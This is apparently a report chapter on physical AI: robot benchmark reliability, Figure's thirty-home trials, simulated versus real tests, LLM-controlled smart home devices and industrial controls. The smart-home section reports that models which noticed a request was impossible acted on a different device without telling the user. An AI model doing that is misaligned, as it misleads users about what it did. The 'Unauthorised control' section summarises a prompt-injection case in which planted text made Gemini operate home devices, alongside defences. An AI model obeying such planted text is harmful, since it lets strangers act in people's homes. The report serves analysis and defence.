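In 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a set of household challenges for robots, including opening a door with a key and spreading peanut butter. He had looked for tasks that would be too hard for robots with simple grippers and no sense of touch. The company Physical Intelligence did most of them within months, using cameras alone. Holson admits in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he "wildly underestimated" such robots. But doing a task once on video doesn't show that a robot can do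 it reliably or quickly. Rivière and Denain put the company's average success rate on these tasks at about 52%, and its robot took about five times as long as a person to open the door with the key.

### How the test affects the score

A company can raise its success rate by choosing easier tasks, without improving its robot. If DeepMind had published only the result for unscrewing bulbs, its robot hands would look nearly ready for work.

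A robot's success rate also depends on where it is tested. Figure trained Helix 02, its earlier model, on data from the places where the robots would work. A success rate measured in those places is weak evidence of how well the robots would do somewhere with higher counters and differently shaped plates.

Whether a slow attempt counts as a success can depend on the time limit. AMP1 had a five-minute limit that excluded the time for reasoning. Its successes with the bowl and plate took eight minutes on average, so some or all of them would have counted as failures if the limit had included that time.

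People also usually tidy up between trials. If a robot knocks a cup under the sofa, someone retrieves it before the next attempt. In a home with no one to do this, the cup stays there, and one failure can cause others. Trials that each start fresh therefore tend to overstate how well a robot would do over a whole day.

Showing that a robot is highly reliable takes many trials. A robot would need about 300 attempts without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that its true success rate is at least 99% (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Showing 99.9% would take about 3,000. At AMP1's average of 280 seconds per success, 300 attempts would take 23 hours and 3,000 would take nearly ten days, not counting the time to reset the scene. A busy warehouse robot makes that many picks in normal work, but few laboratories run that many trials.

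### Why long tasks are hard

If a robot gets each step of a task right with probability p and its errors are independent, the probability that it gets all n steps right is

P(whole task) = p^n

Helix 02's dishwasher video contains 61 actions by Figure's count. With n = 61, small differences in p matter a great deal:

| Success rate per step | Success rate for 61 steps |
|---|---|
| 98% | 29% |
| 99% | 54% |
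| 99.9% | 94% |

To finish the whole job 90% of the time, the robot would need to get each step right about 99.8% of the time. The same formula applies to OpenAI's hand, where a 20% success rate over 26 turns corresponds to about 94% per turn. The hand was fairly reliable at turning the cube but still failed to solve most of the hardest puzzles.

The formula assumes that any mistake ruins the task. A robot that notices a missed grasp can simply try again. If it notices a share d of its mistakes and gets one more attempt at each, its success rate per step becomes

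p′ = p + (1 − p) × d × p

With p = 0.98 and d = 0.9, p′ is about 0.9976, and the success rate over 61 steps rises from 29% to 87% with no change in the robot's basic skill. If the robot notices only half of its mistakes, the success rate is 54%, the same as if its error rate per step were halved. The gain from noticing mistakes helps explain why AMP1 did so well on tasks where the trained policies kept repeating an impossible grasp.

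Retrying has limits. A robot can't undo breaking a glass, and a second attempt takes time. It may also fail again for the same reason, for example because the robot's camera can't see transparent objects.

Errors of that kind also break the assumption of independence. If a robot never makes a mistake in half of all kitchens but gets only 96% of steps right in the other half, perhaps because the plates are shiny, its average is still 98% per step. It finishes 61 steps every time in the first group and 8% of the time in the second. Its overall rate is therefore 54%, rather than the 29% expected if errors were independent, though an owner would care more about which kind of kitchen they have.

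### Thirty unfamiliar homes

On September 17, 2026, Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its humanoid robots to work there "without any new training". The robots ran a new model, Helix 2.5, and did three chores that required them to walk around and use both hands.

Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules Figure set before its trials of a humanoid robot. To tidy a living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with one minute per toy. It had three minutes to fold each towel, and the four corners had to end up within an inch of each other. To make a bed, it had to move the pillows and both corners of the duvet into the top third of the bed and smooth the cloth, with one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet.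 There was no partial credit, and a trial counted as a failure if a person stepped in for safety.

For each chore, Figure compared two policies with the same design and the same training data for that chore. Only one had first learned from Index, Figure's large collection of recordings of people's everyday actions. A Korean forum post, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), gives the counts from Figure's chart. A towel trial counted as a success only if the robot folded all four towels and put them in the basket.

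| Chore | Without pretraining on Index | With pretraining on Index |
|---|---|---|
| Fold towels | 12/140 (9%) | 87/140 (62%) |
| Put away toys | 7/140 (5%) | 56/140 (40%) |
| Make a bed | 16/140 (11%) | 94/140 (67%) |
| All three | 35/420 (8%) | 237/420 (56%) |

Figure reports 9% for the policies without pretraining, but the counts come to 8.3%. Either way, pretraining made a very large difference, and the comparison is convincing because Figure changed nothing else. Infobae adds that the evaluations were blind.

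The toys have the lowest success rate mainly because there are so many of them. If the robot's errors were independent, a 40% success rate with 14 toys would correspond to about 94% per toy. The towel result would correspond to about 89% per towel, so each toy was probably easier than each towel. By the same calculation, pretraining raised the success rate per toy from about 81% to 94%, which is enough to raise the rate for the whole room from 5% to 40%.

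"Zero-shot" here meant that Figure had collected no data in the 30 homes and that the toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the training data for the chores. Figure checked the training data for these objects with an AI model, followed by human review. The sofas, beds and folding surfaces belonged to the homes.

Figure had already trained a separate version of the model for each chore, using data from other places, so a robot making a bed didn't have to work out from an instruction what to do. Infobae reports that no single chore made up more than 1.90% of Index, but that can still be a lot of data. The Kommersant columnist Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that Index grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, or some 50,000 hours a day. If one chore made up 1.90% of the new video, Index would gain about 960 hours of people doing that chore each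 day.

People still helped between trials by scattering the toys, crumpling the towels and unmaking the beds. In one of Figure's videos, a person also hands the robot the basket, according to 凤凰网's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). In the same video, the robot misses the last item, changes its angle and tries again. The robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels. In other trials, it stepped back to reposition itself or walked around the bed to fix a fold.

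The 56% result is fairly precise by the standards of robotics. If all 420 trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 52% to 61%. The true uncertainty is larger because each home had 14 trials on average, and a difficult home would lower the results of several trials at once. All the homes were in one region, and Figure ran the test itself.

Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with a version of Helix 02 that had trained in the place where it was tested. Helix 2.5 matched its success rate with half as much training data for the task. In a separate experiment, Figure trained four models on increasing amounts of Index, with the largest amount eight times the smallest. The models' errors in predicting the robot's movements fell so regularly that the company could forecast the largest model's error before training it. That is a good reason to expect further improvement, though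 a lower prediction error doesn't directly show how much better a robot will be at tasks such as making beds.

Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that a household product would have to work safely around children, pets and hot appliances, and succeed nearly every time. Figure itself does not consider general-purpose humanoid robotics solved, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*.

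### Household tasks in simulation

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives best success rates of 89.4% on RLBench and 12.4% on full household activities in BEHAVIOR-1K, both of which are simulated tests. In RLBench, a robot arm does short tasks at a table, such as opening a drawer or stacking blocks. Most published scores cover 18 of its tasks, and the policies usually train on 100 demonstrations of each. In BEHAVIOR-1K, a robot must move through a house, find things and change their state over several minutes.

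The second result, 12.4%, is the winning score in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest with 50 tasks in a simulator. Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge* lists the top five teams' scores on task arrangements they had not seen. With ten arrangements per task, the winner completed 62 of 500 trials. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, presents this result as evidence that humanoid robots fail at about 88% of household tasks, but the contest did not test any humanoid in a home.

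| Team | Full success | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective | 12.4% | 26.0% |
| Comet (NVIDIA) | 11.4% | 25.1% |
| SimpleAI Robot | 10.8% | 15.9% |
| The North Star (Huawei) | 7.6% | 12.0% |
| Embodied Intelligence | 5.2% | 9.5% |

The official ranking uses the "Q-score", which gives partial credit. Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* defines it as the share of a task's sub-goals that the robot achieves. Stanford prefers it because it distinguishes between policies that would otherwise all score zero.

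Together, the two columns also show how far the failed trials got. The winner's successes contributed 12.4 points to its score of 26.0. The other 13.6 points came from the 87.6% of trials that failed, so those trials achieved only about 16% of their sub-goals on average, and few can have come close to succeeding.

The tasks were long, and the time limit was fairly strict. People had recorded 200 demonstrations of each task, about 1,200 hours across all tasks, or an average of seven minutes per demonstration. Stanford allowed a robot twice the average human time for each task. A slow but careful robot could therefore fail some tasks by running out of time.

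These results are a year old, and newer systems are much stronger. The winner had adapted π0.5, which AMP1 has since beaten by a wide margin on other tests. Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2026) doubled the number of tasks to 100 and provided 1,950 hours of demonstrations. Its winners are scheduled to be announced on November 4.

### Skill without understanding

A robot can do well in a test without understanding any instructions. The winning BEHAVIOR team explain in their summary, *BEHAVIOR Challenge 1st Place*, that they removed the language model and gave each of the 50 tasks its own learned code, so the robot in effect received a task number instead of a sentence. Their model release, *behavior submission*, contains four versions, each for a different group of tasks. This was a sensible way to win because the tasks were known in advance, but the 12.4% measures only skill at those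 50 tasks, and the robot couldn't have attempted any others.

Even a policy that receives instructions may ignore them. In 2025, LIBERO-PRO tested this by altering an older simulated benchmark on which several VLAs scored above 90%. When the testers changed the objects, starting positions, instructions or surroundings, success rates could fall to zero. Some policies kept reaching for the usual spot after the testers replaced the target with an irrelevant object, and nonsense instructions barely changed what they did. The policies had evidently learned which movement went with which scene, which was enough for a high score in the original test, where each scene came with a familiar instruction.

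A test can separate a robot's skill at handling objects from its understanding of instructions by keeping the scene the same and changing only the request. Physical Intelligence did this by swapping the destinations for rubbish and dishes. The task required only familiar grasps, so its older models failed because they didn't follow the instruction.

The opposite problem is also common. For example, Claude Mythos Preview needed a cursor to measure where objects were. More robot data or better measuring tools would help with that kind of failure, but clearer instructions would not.

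### Why simulated and real results differ

Friction is a good example of how a simulator can mislead. To hold an object between two fingers without letting it slip, a gripper has to satisfy

2 × μ × N ≥ m × g

where μ is the friction coefficient, N is the force from each finger, m is the object's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A half-kilogram bottle weighs 4.9 newtons. If the simulator sets μ to 0.8, each finger needs to press with 3.1 newtons. On a wet bottle with μ = 0.3, each finger needs 8.2. A policy that learns to press with 4 newtons would hold the bottle every time in simulation and drop every wet one.

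Engineers can vary the friction during training, as they do for walking robots, but contact depends on more than friction. Real fingertips deform, cloth folds in many ways, and a plug can jam if slightly tilted. Simulators simplify all of this to run quickly. Rivière and Denain give this as one reason navigation is ahead of manipulation, since a robot that is 10 cm off course can still cross a room but can't pick up a glass.

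Real equipment also fails in ways that a simulator rarely includes, such as a motor overheating while the arm waits for a command.

Simulated tests aren't always easier than real ones. A simulator's automatic checker can reject a correct result, as happened in some of AMP1's attempts. With Claude Opus 5.5, AMP1 succeeded in 82.8% of attempts on the simulated RoboLab-120 and 96% on real arms. The tasks were different, so this doesn't show that using real arms was easier, but it does mean nobody can convert a simulated score into a real one by subtracting a fixed amount.

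Simulation remains popular because real tests are expensive. According to Rivière and Denain, the Toyota Research Institute ran 47,000 simulated attempts and 1,800 real ones to compare a pretrained model with policies trained for single tasks. The pretrained model did at least as well on nearly all the tasks. The blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that someone has to put everything back after each attempt with a real robot, which tests of language models don't require.

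RoboArena reduces the cost by sharing the work. Volunteers run pairs of policies on real robots and judge which did better. As another post on the same blog, *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, explains, the results produce an Elo rating like those in chess. Under the usual formula, a policy rated d points above another should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A policy rated 100 points above another beats it about 64% of the time. These ratings can rank policies even though no two tests are the same, and new tasks make it harder to train for the benchmark. But the ratings only compare policies with each other, so a policy that drops the cup can still come first if all the others drop it sooner. Some teams that volunteered to assess policies for RoboArena also did not complete all their assigned evaluations.

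Other organisers use simulation to decide which teams get time on a real robot. The Chinese robot maker AGIBOT (2026) attracted 526 teams to a contest that began with automated online tests and ended in Vienna, where the finalists controlled its G2 humanoid. In a separate supermarket test, participants' programs controlled real robots over the internet. Teams can take part in such a test without owning a robot, but the host still has to maintain the machines and restock the shelves.

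### Which tasks robots can do

Rivière and Denain reviewed 11 handling tasks in February 2026. They rated each task by the best robot for it, whatever the robot's shape, and considered reliability, speed, cost, and performance with new objects and in new places.

| Task | Rating | Best evidence | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place varied items | In commercial use | Over 99% reliability in warehouses | Ability to move around freely |
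| Sort packages | Validated in the lab | About 95% accuracy for an hour, four times slower than a worker | Other types of package |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in the lab | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | The full range of clothes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in the lab | Worked in unfamiliar homes | Reliable success on the first try |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits | 100% with four rigid connectors, 27 seconds each | Working inside a cramped case |
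| Insert small objects | Significant limits | 83% at threading shoelaces | New locks, keys and earphones |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | Loaded a dishwasher and started it | Small cutlery, and the whole job in one go |
| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits | Carried a bag out of a building by lift | Removing the bag from its bin and closing it |
| Water plants | Significant limits | Poured from a can, partly onto leaves and floor | Accuracy, other plants |
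| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | Held planks while a person put in the screws | Tools and small parts |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Made a sandwich and an omelette | Pasta, salad and learning new recipes |

Only one of the 11 tasks, a warehouse job, was in commercial use, because the job is simple and a warehouse can adapt its layout to the robot. Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle elsewhere is poor transfer, meaning that robots struggle with new objects and places. They advise readers not to assume that a robot can cope with these unless it has done so in a test. They are less worried about speed. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but a robot can work 20 hours a day, and few owners would mind if the laundry took all afternoon while they were out.

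The table is partly out of date. In July, a humanoid running Gemini Robotics 2 closed a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts, a step that neither robot in the review had shown. AMP1 has handled a wide variety of objects without training on them. The Helix 2.5 trial reported a success rate over hundreds of attempts in places and with objects new to the robot, which Rivière and Denain found lacking in most demonstrations.

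They estimate that a robot costing about $20,000 would find a large market if it could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability. Helix 2.5 folded a set of four towels 62% of the time. Under the p^n formula, folding the whole set 90% of the time would require cutting its failure rate per towel from about 11% to under 3%. Tidying 14 toys with 90% reliability would require a proportionally larger cut, from a failure rate of about 6% per toy to less than 1%.

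## Networked devices: how software reaches physical equipment

A robot that tidies a room has to find, grasp and carry each toy. An electric door lock doesn't have to find or grasp anything, because its maker has already attached the motor to the bolt. The same is true of thermostats, blinds, valves and pumps, which come connected to what they control. Each device can do only one thing, but it usually does it when the right command arrives. Success therefore depends mainly on software choosing the right command and getting it to the device.

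### How many devices there are, and how many can act

The "internet of things" (IoT) is equipment, other than ordinary computers and phones, that connects to a network. Transforma Insights' *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025* (2026) estimates that 21 billion devices were active at the end of 2025, and forecasts growth of 9% a year to 48 billion in 2035. The market research firm adds up estimates for more than 250 applications, country by country. Almost 60% of the devices belong to consumers.

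A rival firm, IoT Analytics, estimates 21.1 billion devices for the same date, 13% more than a year earlier. It excludes computers, phones, tablets and simple one-way tags, and counts a device with two kinds of connection only once. IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025) reproduces the firm's forecast of 39 billion for 2030.

The two firms' totals agree more closely than their counts of devices on mobile phone networks. Transforma Insights counts 2.4 billion such devices and IoT Analytics counts 4.7 billion, according to Bug's *Broj IoT veza porastao je za 13 % u 2025*. Advanced Television's *Cellular IoT connectivity revenues at €14.5bn in 2025* (2026) gives a third firm's count, 4.2 billion from Berg Insight. If Transforma Insights and IoT Analytics agree on the total but differ by 2.3 billion on these devices, their counts of all other devices must differ by about as much in the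 other direction.

The consultancy Analysys Mason forecasts far fewer connections, 8.4 billion by 2034 (Saunders and Kasujee, 2026, *IoT forecast*), probably because it uses a narrower definition. In 2020, the firm's method covered mainly mobile networks and low-power long-range radio (Mackenzie, 2020, *IoT forecast*). That leaves out most devices on Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and Transforma Insights estimates that such short-range connections make up about 80% of the total.

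Nobody knows what share of these devices can act rather than only measure, and no published total separates the two. Some official definitions of the internet of things mention remote control, as an OECD comparison found, but others require only that devices collect and exchange data.

The share of connected devices with actuators varies a lot by setting. The LoRa Alliance (2026), which promotes a low-power radio standard, reports 150 million devices. Its examples are mostly meters, sensors and trackers, though a few, such as smart padlocks, can act. In homes, most kinds of device can act. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of home assistants from the Chinese appliance maker Midea and four universities, lists 12 representative device categories, including lights, locks, curtains and ovens, and only the sensors cannot change anything. If a tenth of the world's connected devices had actuators, that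 would be 2.1 billion devices, compared with a few million industrial robots.

### From a sentence to a bolt

Suppose someone says to a smart speaker in the bedroom, "Good night, secure the front door." Software turns the sound into text and passes it to a language model, along with a list of the home's devices and what each can do. The model selects the operation that fits the request and produces a tool call, a short structured message that ordinary software can check and carry out. Here it might be "front_door.lock.lock()". In Amazon's assistant Alexa+, the tool call goes to what Amazon calls an "expert", a group of systems and instructions for one type of task.

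The command then takes one of two routes. On the cloud route, the assistant's servers contact the lock maker's servers, which check that the user has linked the two accounts. The lock maker's servers then send the command over a connection that the lock, or a small bridge near it, keeps open. On the local route, a hub in the house sends the command without using the internet. On both routes, the command usually travels the last few metres by radio.

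A small processor in the lock receives the command and runs the motor until a sensor registers that the bolt has reached its end position. The lock sends its new state, "locked", back along the same route, and the assistant tells the user that the door is locked.

Shared standards save companies from writing separate software for every pair of products. Matter, an industry standard for smart home devices, defines the commands devices accept and the states they report, so products from different makers can work together. MQTT is a lightweight messaging protocol in which devices publish short messages on named topics and a central program, the broker, forwards them to each topic's subscribers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives AI applications a standard way to find and call tools that other programs offer.

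Choosing the right operation is hard for a model because a home can have hundreds of them. A home with ten rooms, five devices in each and four operations per device has 200. *Trail* (Masood, Vasisht and Gupta, 2026) splits the choice into three smaller ones. A small model running inside the home chooses a room, then a device in that room, then an operation on that device, so in this example it chooses from at most ten options at a time. It can't invent a device, because every option comes from the home's own list.

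The system, Trail, also has a rule for when to refuse. It multiplies the probabilities of the three choices:

confidence = p(room) × p(device | room) × p(operation | room, device)

If the probabilities are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98, the confidence is about 0.84. If the request is only "turn off the light" and there are lights in two rooms, the model might give each room 0.5, so the confidence can't exceed 0.5. If the threshold were 0.6, Trail would refuse rather than guess. In a test that varied the homes and how they were described, Trail was right 85.3% of the time, compared with 69.8% for a similar model that wrote its commands freely. On more ordinary requests, Trail did slightly worse than the best alternative.

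### Where the chain breaks

An assistant may not have permission to do what the user wants. Home Assistant, a free program that runs on a home computer and controls devices from many makers, has a built-in interface for language models that excludes all administrative tasks. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) found this too limiting, so it used its own set of tools and let the user grant or revoke access instantly. The study connected no critical devices, to keep the risk low.

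Devices also go offline when a battery runs down, a router restarts or the maker's servers fail. If commands travel through the cloud, a failure hundreds of kilometres away can stop a lamp from responding to someone standing beside it. An app may then keep showing the last state it received, which could be hours old.

Choosing the wrong device is a more worrying failure, because a device still acts. Masood and colleagues gave seven requests to three sizes of an older small model, Qwen2.5. When asked to turn on a bedroom air conditioner that didn't exist, the two smaller versions changed the living room thermostat instead. When asked to turn off "the light" in a home with two, all three switched off the one in the living room. The largest version responded to "good night, secure the front door" with commands to unlock the door and then lock it.

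Larger models make similar mistakes. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models in a simulated home whose devices follow the Matter standard. When a user asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to warm the kitchen with a heat pump, but the kitchen didn't have one, the model turned on the heat pump in the living room. In such cases, the model often noticed that the request was impossible but did something else instead of telling the user.

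In more than 40% of the successful attempts at direct commands in the same tests, the model first made an invalid call, then read the error message and corrected it. For example, it might have tried to set the fan speed of an air purifier that was still off. The model can't correct scheduled commands this way, because the simulator, like real home platforms, confirms only that it has stored the schedule. If a command fails an hour later, the model receives no error.

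Seo and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 repaired 55% to 67% of its failed scheduled commands when they told it immediately that the commands had failed. When they only asked it to check its own work, it repaired at most 18.5% of the tasks in which one device had to act when another finished, and none in which two devices had to finish together.

A device's confirmation may not match what has happened in the room, even when it arrives promptly. A smart plug reports that it is on when its internal switch has closed, even if the lamp has a dead bulb. A lock can extend its bolt while the door is ajar and still report "locked". To detect this, the system needs another sensor, such as a contact switch on the door frame, and software that compares the two readings.

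### What home assistants can control in 2026

Alexa+ is the most widely documented of the new assistants. Amazon reports tens of millions of customers and connections to tens of thousands of services and devices. According to Amazon's *Controlling Your Smart Home with Alexa+*, the assistant can respond to one sentence by switching on lights in two rooms and opening the blinds. It can also act on a remark such as "It's dark in this room". It works with any device the household has connected, including thermostats, locks and robot vacuum cleaners.

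VirasoroVirtual's *Alexa Plus* (2026) summarises a reviewer's year with Alexa+ at home. She found that it controlled the house better than the old Alexa, and that simple requests such as setting a timer now took three to five seconds, down from 10 to 15 in her first tests. But it couldn't reliably make coffee, even with a Bosch machine designed to work with it. She had also spent months rebuilding her smart home from scratch, deleting old routines and duplicate devices. People do a good deal of work beforehand so that a program can find a connected device such as a lamp, even though nobody steers it.

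Other reviewers disagree about whether Alexa+ is an improvement. Mint's *Amazon Alexa+ review* calls home control its biggest gain. mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* describes going back to the old version within a week, because Alexa+ mixed up rooms and devices and once tried to turn up the heating when asked to set the brightness of a lamp. Several readers replied that it worked well for them, though some had found it slower. One reader with only a basic setup pointed out that the size of the home could explain part of the difference.

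Google's equivalent, Gemini for Home, controls devices connected to the Google Home app. *Google rolls out an update that finally tightens the screws on Gemini* (Diaz, 2026) reported that it had been having problems before a large update at the end of October. Days later, *Google Home’s new updates include smoother Gemini responses, Nest Cam improvements* (Morgan, 2026) reported better support for Matter.

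Home Assistant gives its users more control. They decide which devices a language model can see, and can let outside AI programs use Home Assistant's controls through MCP. They can also run the model on their own computer, so that commands never leave the house. Small local models are less capable, but often good enough for simple homes. *AdaHome* (2026) reports that one such model carried out 86.7% of direct commands correctly in a test with 12 devices.

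### How often they get it right

SMH-Bench measured error rates, which reviews can't provide, by testing 13 language models on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. The models started with little more than lists of rooms and devices and had to look up the rest. A task counted as a success only if every target device ended in the right state and nothing else changed. The table compares the best model with the smallest.

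| Type of request | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Single command | 94.0% | 69.3% |
| Several devices or conditions | 84.4% | 45.6% |
| Vague request, such as a complaint about the heat | 92.0% | 72.0% |
| Rule for later, such as lights that respond to motion | 64.0% | 21.3% |
| Request that depends on the conversation so far | 88.5% | 65.0% |
| Request that depends on the user's preferences | 86.0% | 57.0% |
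| Question about the home | 88.0% | 76.0% |
| All tasks | 85.2% | 56.5% |

The best model's error rate was therefore 14.8% overall and 6% for single commands. A household that gave 20 such commands a day would see roughly one mistake daily. That would be a nuisance with a lamp, but few people would accept it with a lock or an oven.

Nearly every model had the most trouble setting rules that would take effect later, which fits what Seo and colleagues found. In their tests, the strongest model, GPT-5.1, succeeded in 86% of direct commands but only 56% to 72% of scheduling tasks. Models also did worse in homes with more devices, since there were more ways to choose wrongly. Looking things up and asking questions helped most with vague requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 61.3% of these when it had to answer at once from a summary of the home, and 91.3% when it could investigate first.

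Progress has been rapid, though the tests differ too much for an exact comparison. In *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o failed every request that combined several impossible commands, but it got 62% of them right when given four worked examples. The score of zero was harsh, because one mistake failed the whole request and the model had rejected many of the individual commands. Gemini 3.1 Pro is no longer Google's best model, so current error rates are probably lower.

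These figures measure only whether the model sends the right command. In SMH-Bench's simulator, a valid command always works, so there are no flat batteries, dropped connections or jammed bolts. In a real home, those failures would occur on top of the model's own mistakes.

Language models can also be slow to respond. In Seo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 took 79 seconds on average for a direct command and GPT-4.1 took 23, longer than it would take to turn on a light by hand. Trail avoids most of this delay because its model scores a short list of options instead of writing out its reasoning.

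### Is the internet a robot?

In *Click Here to Kill Everyone*, Bruce Schneier compares the internet's sensors to eyes and ears, its actuators to hands and feet, and the computers in between to a brain. Since the whole system senses, thinks and acts, he concludes that people are building a robot the size of the world without realising it. He concedes that this robot has no single body or goal and no central brain.

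Software no longer needs a machine of its own to have physical effects, but a robot has the advantage that it can combine its movements. The arm in Apple's AMP1 experiments used one gripper to push, pour, stack and lift. A home with 135 connected devices can't do anything similar, because each device has one narrow effect and most of these effects don't combine into anything new. An assistant can start the washing machine, for example, but it can't put the clothes in, and adding more light bulbs wouldn't change that.

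Networked devices also have different owners. A camera in one house and a lock in another may use the same kind of chip and the same cloud provider, but ordinarily no program can use input from the camera to control the lock. By Franklin and Graesser's definition, the internet contains a very large number of small agents, most about as complex as a thermostat, rather than one large agent.

The argument is much stronger when a single program controls many devices of the same kind. A company that sells a million thermostats can usually send a command to all of them, and although each thermostat has only one narrow effect, the effects add up.

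### A hundred thousand thermostats

Electricity companies already use this. On hot afternoons, when air conditioners push demand close to what the grid can supply, they pay households to let a program raise their thermostats by a degree or two. Suppose 100,000 homes take part, each with an air conditioner that draws 3 kW and runs half the time. Together they use

100,000 × 3 kW × 0.5 = 150 MW

which is about the output of a small gas-fired power station. If the program raises every thermostat from 24°C to 26°C, all the air conditioners stop until the houses have warmed by two degrees. In a simple model of a house that starts at 24°C when it is 35°C outside, the indoor temperature after t hours is

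T = 35 − 11 × e^(−t/10)

The 10 in the exponent, measured in hours, sets how slowly the house warms. The house reaches 26°C after 10 × ln(11/9), or about two hours. During that time the grid supplies 150 MW less. The air conditioners then start again, but a house at 26°C needs only 9/11 as much cooling as before, so the saving falls to about 27 MW. Real houses differ, and sunlight through the windows warms many of them faster.

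The end of the event needs more care than the beginning. If the program returned every thermostat to 24°C at once, all 100,000 air conditioners would start together and draw 300 MW, twice the normal amount. In the same simple model, they would run for about an hour and 40 minutes before the houses were cool again, using about 250 MWh more than normal after saving 300 MWh in the first two hours. So the pool mainly moves demand to a later hour, and the program should reset the thermostats in groups to avoid creating a new peak.

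Unreliable devices matter less in a pool of thermostats than in almost any other physical AI system. When a robot unloads a dishwasher, one failed action can spoil the whole job, but a thermostat that fails to respond only makes the total drop in demand slightly smaller. If each of 100,000 thermostats has an 80% chance of responding, because some are offline and some owners override the change, the grid operator can expect 80,000 homes to respond, give or take about 250, and demand to fall by 120 MW. The operator also doesn't need to trust the devices' own reports, because the grid's meters measure the drop.

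This calculation assumes that failures are independent. If the company's servers go down, none of the thermostats responds. An incorrect command would also reach all of them, and the program that can switch off 150 MW of demand could switch on the same amount at the worst moment. Schneier's concern about connected devices applies best to cases like this, where many harmless machines depend on one piece of software.

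None of this requires a language model. A short program with a weather forecast can run the pool, and a person at the electricity company usually decides when to use it. A more capable AI system could choose the timing better and allow for how quickly each house warms up, but it could still do only one thing with a thermostat.

### Industrial control systems

Power stations, waterworks and chemical plants also connect sensors and actuators over networks, but there a wrong command can flood a street or burst a pipe. The basic component is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads its inputs, runs a fixed program and sets its outputs, often repeating this cycle every few milliseconds. A PLC beside a water tank might start a pump when the level falls below 40% and stop it when the level rises above 90%. It keeps doing this even if every outside connection fails.

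Operators in a control room watch the readings and change settings, such as the 90%, through supervisory software. An AI system that needs several seconds per decision is too slow to replace the PLC, but it could do some of the operators' work. Google has used AI this way to cool its data centres. A system that DeepMind described in 2018 read thousands of sensors every five minutes and chose new settings for the cooling equipment. The local control system checked each setting against its own safety limits before applying it, and human operators could take back control at any time.

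Several barriers separate such equipment from office computers and the internet. Engineers put the controllers on their own network, behind firewalls, with a buffer zone for any data that has to cross. Some sites use one-way links, which let measurements out but physically can't carry commands in. Dangerous processes also have an independent safety system with its own sensors and valves, so that even a PLC with entirely wrong instructions should not be able to overfill a pressure vessel. Mechanical relief valves add protection that doesn't depend on software.

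The barriers are often weaker in practice than in design. Industrial equipment may run for 20 years, and many older protocols cannot check who sent a command. Updating the software can mean stopping the plant, so operators put it off. Maintenance firms also want remote access, and each connection opens a gap in the separation between the equipment and outside networks. In November 2023, intruders reached a controller that regulated pressure at a pumping station run by the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff switched to running the pumps by hand, so the water supply was not affected.

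A general-purpose AI model cannot reach an industrial plant whose network is well separated from outside networks unless someone at the plant connects it. This separation doesn't depend on how the model behaves, which is its main advantage over the safeguards in home assistants.

### Unauthorised control

An assistant that reads emails, web pages or calendars may read text written by strangers. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in such text and the model follows them. In August 2025, researchers from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach showed that planted text could make Google's Gemini assistant switch off lights, open shutters and turn on a boiler in a real home. They had told Google months earlier, and by the time they published, the company had added protections, including asking users for confirmation more often.

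No known training method makes a language model completely immune to planted text, so it's safer to limit what the model can do. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* describes an assistant whose tools the researchers wrote by hand, partly for this reason. If no tool can unlock the door, planted text can't make the assistant unlock it. A home platform can also require a code or a tap on the owner's phone before it opens a lock or starts an oven. This makes the assistant less autonomous, because a person has to approve each of these actions, but the loss is small if it can still control the lights and heating alone.

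Connected robots have also had ordinary security flaws that don't involve an AI model. In 2024, strangers took control of Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American homes, drove them around and shouted at the owners through the speakers. Ecovacs promised a software update to make the affected vacuum model more secure. In September 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw that could give an attacker full control of several Unitree robots, including the G1 humanoid. Unitree replied that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

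An intruder who takes control of a machine can use whatever abilities it has. Someone who hijacks a lock can move its bolt, while someone who hijacks a humanoid robot can make it walk, carry things and record what its cameras see. The same kind of flaw therefore becomes more serious as robots become more capable. A fix protects only machines whose owners install it.

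## Automated laboratories and hired people

The machines in an automated laboratory can do more together than the connected devices in a home, because they pass a plastic plate from one to the next. The plate has rows of tiny wells and is a standard size that every machine can hold. One machine drops liquid into the wells, another keeps the plate warm and a third measures the result. An AI model that can send instructions to such a laboratory can carry out experiments without a robot of its own. For jobs that no connected machine can do, it can try paying a person.

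### Why laboratories suit software

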